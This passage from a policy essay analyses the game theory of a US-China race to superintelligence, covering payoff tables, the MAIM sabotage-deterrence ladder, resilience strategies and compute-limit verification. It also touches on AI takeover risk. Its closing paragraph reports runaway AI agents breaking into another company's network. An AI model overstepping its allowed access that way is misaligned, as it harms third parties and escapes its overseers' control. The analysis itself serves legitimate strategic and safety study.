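Not every government would think a catastrophe ten times as bad as being dominated. If a government rated the harm from catastrophe at only 100, the same as from domination, racing would be its best choice even with risks of 10% and 20%. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. By contrast, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton is said to have accepted a risk of no more than about three in a million that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

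The model leaves out a great deal. Governments can speed up a little, watch their rival and slow down again instead of making one irrevocable choice between racing and stopping, which makes it easier to reward restraint. Companies may race regardless of what governments want. The model gives mutual restraint a value of zero, although restraint could delay new medicines. It also omits third countries, sabotage, and leaders who care more about staying in office than about their country's average result.

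The game's most doubtful assumption is that one state wins. If a lead of a few months is not decisive, the prize and the penalty should both be much smaller. But even if there were no prize, two states that raced for it would still get an average of −100 in the first version of the game, because frightened governments can start a war without any superintelligence.

### If the rival will race anyway

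Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue against racing, but they start from payoffs a supporter of racing might accept and revise them step by step.

| View of the race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supporter of racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
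| After adding the benefits of cooperation and deterrence | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A race to build advanced AI creates several dangers. An AI system with the wrong goals might take over, someone might misuse a perfectly obedient system, or a frightened rival might start a war. A series of smaller disruptions might bring down society, or people might gradually hand over power to machines because everyone else was doing so. Better alignment would directly address only the first danger. The others also need laws, treaties and public debate, which take time.

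A race would also make alignment harder. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are little use to a developer who cannot stop without losing the race. If a race made AI advance twice as fast, researchers would also have half as long to study each generation before the next.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. The dangers of a race alone do not change either state's best choice, because racing still has the higher payoff in the second row. In the third row, a state that expects its rival to hold back neither gains nor loses by racing. Restraint becomes clearly better only in the last row, which assumes that the two states would use the time to cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made their case stronger, because holding back alone is less dangerous if the winner is less likely to dominate, but they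 leave its value at 0.

Supporters of racing reply that if China is going to race anyway, most of the danger will exist whatever the United States does. Joining in, they argue, would then add only a little risk and make China much less likely to dominate.

In the game with two states, this reply works if joining the rival's race raises the chance of catastrophe by less than about seven or eight percentage points. Without a catastrophe, joining improves a state's average result from −80 to 0, but each extra percentage point of risk lowers its expected result by 10. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could therefore still disagree about racing, because they have very different estimates of how much danger a second racer adds.

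Katzke and Futerman show how a state might persuade itself to race to build superintelligence. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. If they think those outcomes are equally bad and care only about national survival, they would build it. But the 20% depends partly on what they do. If an agreement with inspections reduced it to 5%, they would be safer holding back.

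Aschenbrenner gave a more ambitious reason to race. He thought that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use part of it to pause and work on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Some safety researchers also want more advanced models sooner, because they learn more from studying powerful systems than weak ones and hope that AI will help with their research.

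Rendall and colleagues doubt that such a plan would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accept American rules or lose a war whose damage the United States could bear. The American government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

Researchers disagree about whether speed is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues, in a collection she wrote with colleagues, that faster AGI development could make relations between rivals more stable. Her essay's title, "Racing toward Clarity", suggests one reason, that governments might misjudge AGI less once they knew what it could do. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition invites disaster. Kreps's argument is less reassuring because a government can't be sure of learning the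 truth before it has to act on its fears.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. The evidence about China supports them for now. Experts dispute whether Beijing wants AGI at all, so an American race could create the competitor it was meant to defeat. The case for racing would become much stronger if, for example, American intelligence found a large secret Chinese project that had begun before any American one.

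### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that does not want to race could instead threaten to stop its rival. Any state that made a bid for AI dominance would then expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

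They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones and buildings.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly steal the model, corrupt its training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete its code.
4. Armed forces strike data centres or the power stations that supply them.
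5. The conflict spreads to many data centres or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed. A data centre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could attack it during construction. They argue that a government that understood this would not try to build superintelligence alone.

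Hendrycks and colleagues still want states to maintain the arrangement deliberately, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972 when they agreed to limit missile defences. Governments would avoid fortifying their data centres, build them far from cities and make clear how they would respond to a dangerous project. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it will give states time and a reason to agree on inspections.

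There is some historical evidence that states sabotage weapons programmes, but less that the sabotage works well. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Stuxnet, a computer worm that appears to have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. Iran soon replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Neither Iran nor China had nuclear weapons at the time, whereas both of today's leading AI powers do.

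### Detection, red lines and escalation

MAIM attracted criticism within weeks. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed changes it would need to work as deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work". Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also published a commentary on it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite all three for reasons MAIM might be unstable and add several of their own.

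A state must find a project before it can sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying to be easy, since a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, a messaging program popular with technology companies, could reveal what most AI companies are doing. But a government also has to avoid attacking harmless projects. Suppose its analysts check 1,000 foreign AI projects, ten of which are dangerous, and they recognise 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly suspect 5% of the others. They will correctly identify nine projects and wrongly suspect about 50, so roughly 85% of their suspicions will be false.

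Hendrycks and colleagues propose reducing such errors by using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules, without revealing secrets. This would help a great deal if it worked, but both states would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspecting AI.

The red lines are also unclear, because the ladder ranks the possible attacks without settling what should trigger each one. A natural trigger is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Their example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. But AI may take over research gradually, as Claude appears to be doing at Anthropic. A foreign government would have to decide whether AI doing 60% or 95% of the research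 was too much, and it might not know the figure unless the company published it.

A late red line would leave little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a recursion might fit a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a government that spent one month confirming its suspicions would give its rival time to make as much progress as previously took ten months. Drawing the line earlier would leave more time but also cover much more ordinary commercial work.

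MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because a state has to act before its rival finishes its AI system, which makes waiting for certainty dangerous. A nuclear state whose missiles can survive a first strike can wait until it is sure that an enemy has attacked. MAIM's threat also works only if the other government already knows about it and believes it, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a warning from the history of nuclear crises that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

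Escalation is the most serious worry. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyber weapons so that they do not need missiles, and think attacks on data centres will probably be unnecessary. But companies will also improve their defences, perhaps by using thousands of AI systems to look for flaws. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if hacking and other sabotage stopped working, states would have only missiles left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was secretly training a dangerous model there.

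Building data centres in remote places would save lives in such an attack. It might also make a leader more willing to order one.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. They can imagine it more easily if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also worry about Taiwan because of its chip factories. An AI race could make the existing dispute over the island more dangerous even if no one attacked a data centre.

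Even successful sabotage would mostly delay AI development. A strike can destroy computers, but a developer can keep copies of its model elsewhere, and researchers will go on finding ways to train AI with less computing power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI down rather than stop it. The extra time could help safety research, although states might spend it training AI systems to defeat one another, which would be a poor way to teach those systems restraint. The two researchers remain undecided about whether governments should try deterrence.

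MAIM is more convincing as a forecast that states will spy on and tamper with one another's AI projects than as a plan for keeping the peace. Spying and tampering are ordinary work for intelligence agencies. Nobody has shown that two governments could agree on when to escalate further, or that they would know when to stop.

### Riding out the race

A government could also try to make losing the race less dangerous. Karl Mueller, a critic of MAIM, developed this approach with a RAND colleague in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They drew on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country whose missiles could "ride out" an attack did not have to launch them at the first warning.

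Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. They neither give specific priority to winning the race nor propose slowing it down. They aim to avoid disaster however AI develops and to keep as many options open as possible.

Resilience might mean spare transformers for power stations, copies of important models in several places, or paper procedures for when networks fail. With these in place, an enemy with better AI would have less to gain from an attack, and American leaders would have less reason to panic if they fell behind, though none of these measures would make the United States the first to reach AGI.

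The game with two states shows why this could matter. Suppose better defences on both sides cut the value of winning from 100 to 50 and the cost of being dominated by the same amount, while the chances of catastrophe stay at 5% and 10%. A state that races alone now gets 0.95 × 40 − 50 = −12, so it would do better to hold back. If its rival races, holding back gives −88 and racing too gives −100. Each state now does best by holding back whatever its rival does, so neither has to trust the other.

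That result requires states to be able to defend against weapons that nobody has seen, and leaders to believe that their defences work. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a broader case for preparing for ordinary AI accidents. It uses scenarios with different costs to show how a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive competitive edge. These results depend on the assumed costs, but the preparations would be useful even if AGI never arrived.

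Resilience can conflict with MAIM, because the threat of sabotage works only if data centres remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of fortification could frighten a rival. This would be another security dilemma, since a country might protect its data centres because it feared an attack, and its rival might conclude that it was preparing to race ahead without fear of sabotage. Protecting hospitals and power grids should cause less alarm than protecting the machines that train frontier models.

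*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances between the great powers, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience alone would not stop companies from building a system they could not control, so some agreed restraint might still be necessary.

### What verified limits would require

An agreement to limit advanced AI would need a clear rule, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model. Inspectors would have to know where most of the advanced chips were and what they were being used for. Governments would also need a plan for responding if someone cheated.

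The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control often fails because a state needs to see enough to trust its rival, but the rival fears that inspectors will learn how to attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements are easiest when a technology's military and civilian forms are easy to tell apart and the technology is not used throughout the armed forces and the economy.

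Katzke and Futerman think AI in general would fail this test but a superintelligence project might pass. Such a project would need unusually large data centres, and nothing else would depend on it until it succeeded. States could also keep the computers that train frontier models apart from those that run military AI, so inspectors would see fewer secrets.

Their distinction may be hard to maintain. The companies that want to build superintelligence also sell chatbots and coding tools, and they may train new models in the same data centres that serve their customers. An inspector who found 100,000 chips running would still have to determine what they were computing. Katzke and Futerman suggest combining satellites with whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat several methods at once.

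The stricter the agreement, the more a hidden data centre would matter. A secret site with 100,000 chips would add little if each country could openly keep sites with a million, but it might be the most powerful in the world if the agreement closed all the large sites. A strict ban would therefore need better inspections than a moderate limit.

Governments would also have to keep lowering the limit on computing power. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given capability each year, the limit would have to fall by 97% in five years to keep blocking that capability. It would eventually cover computers that universities and ordinary businesses use, so even a successful agreement might only postpone the problem.

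Views on enforcement follow from views about the race. Katzke and Futerman think that states which understood the dangers would have little reason to cheat, and that fear of conflict might be enough to restrain them. Hendrycks and colleagues think that states would break a treaty that wasn't backed by the threat of force, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point but find few concrete proposals. Sanctions could make racing alone less attractive. In the first version of the two-state game, a penalty of more than 26 that was certain to be imposed would make a state hold back if its rival did.

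Smaller forms of cooperation would need less trust. Rival states could share methods for testing models or for preventing terrorists from misusing them, without limiting their own research. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other initiatives failed. Such research would make whoever built the first superintelligence more likely to know how to align it, even if that state had broken all its other promises.

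China and the United States have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported. The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither the channel nor the dialogue limits training or grants a right to inspect a data centre.

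The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis. If runaway American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack. An American official could use the channel to explain what had happened and help stop the agents. Without inspections, though, the Chinese officials would have little way to check the explanation.
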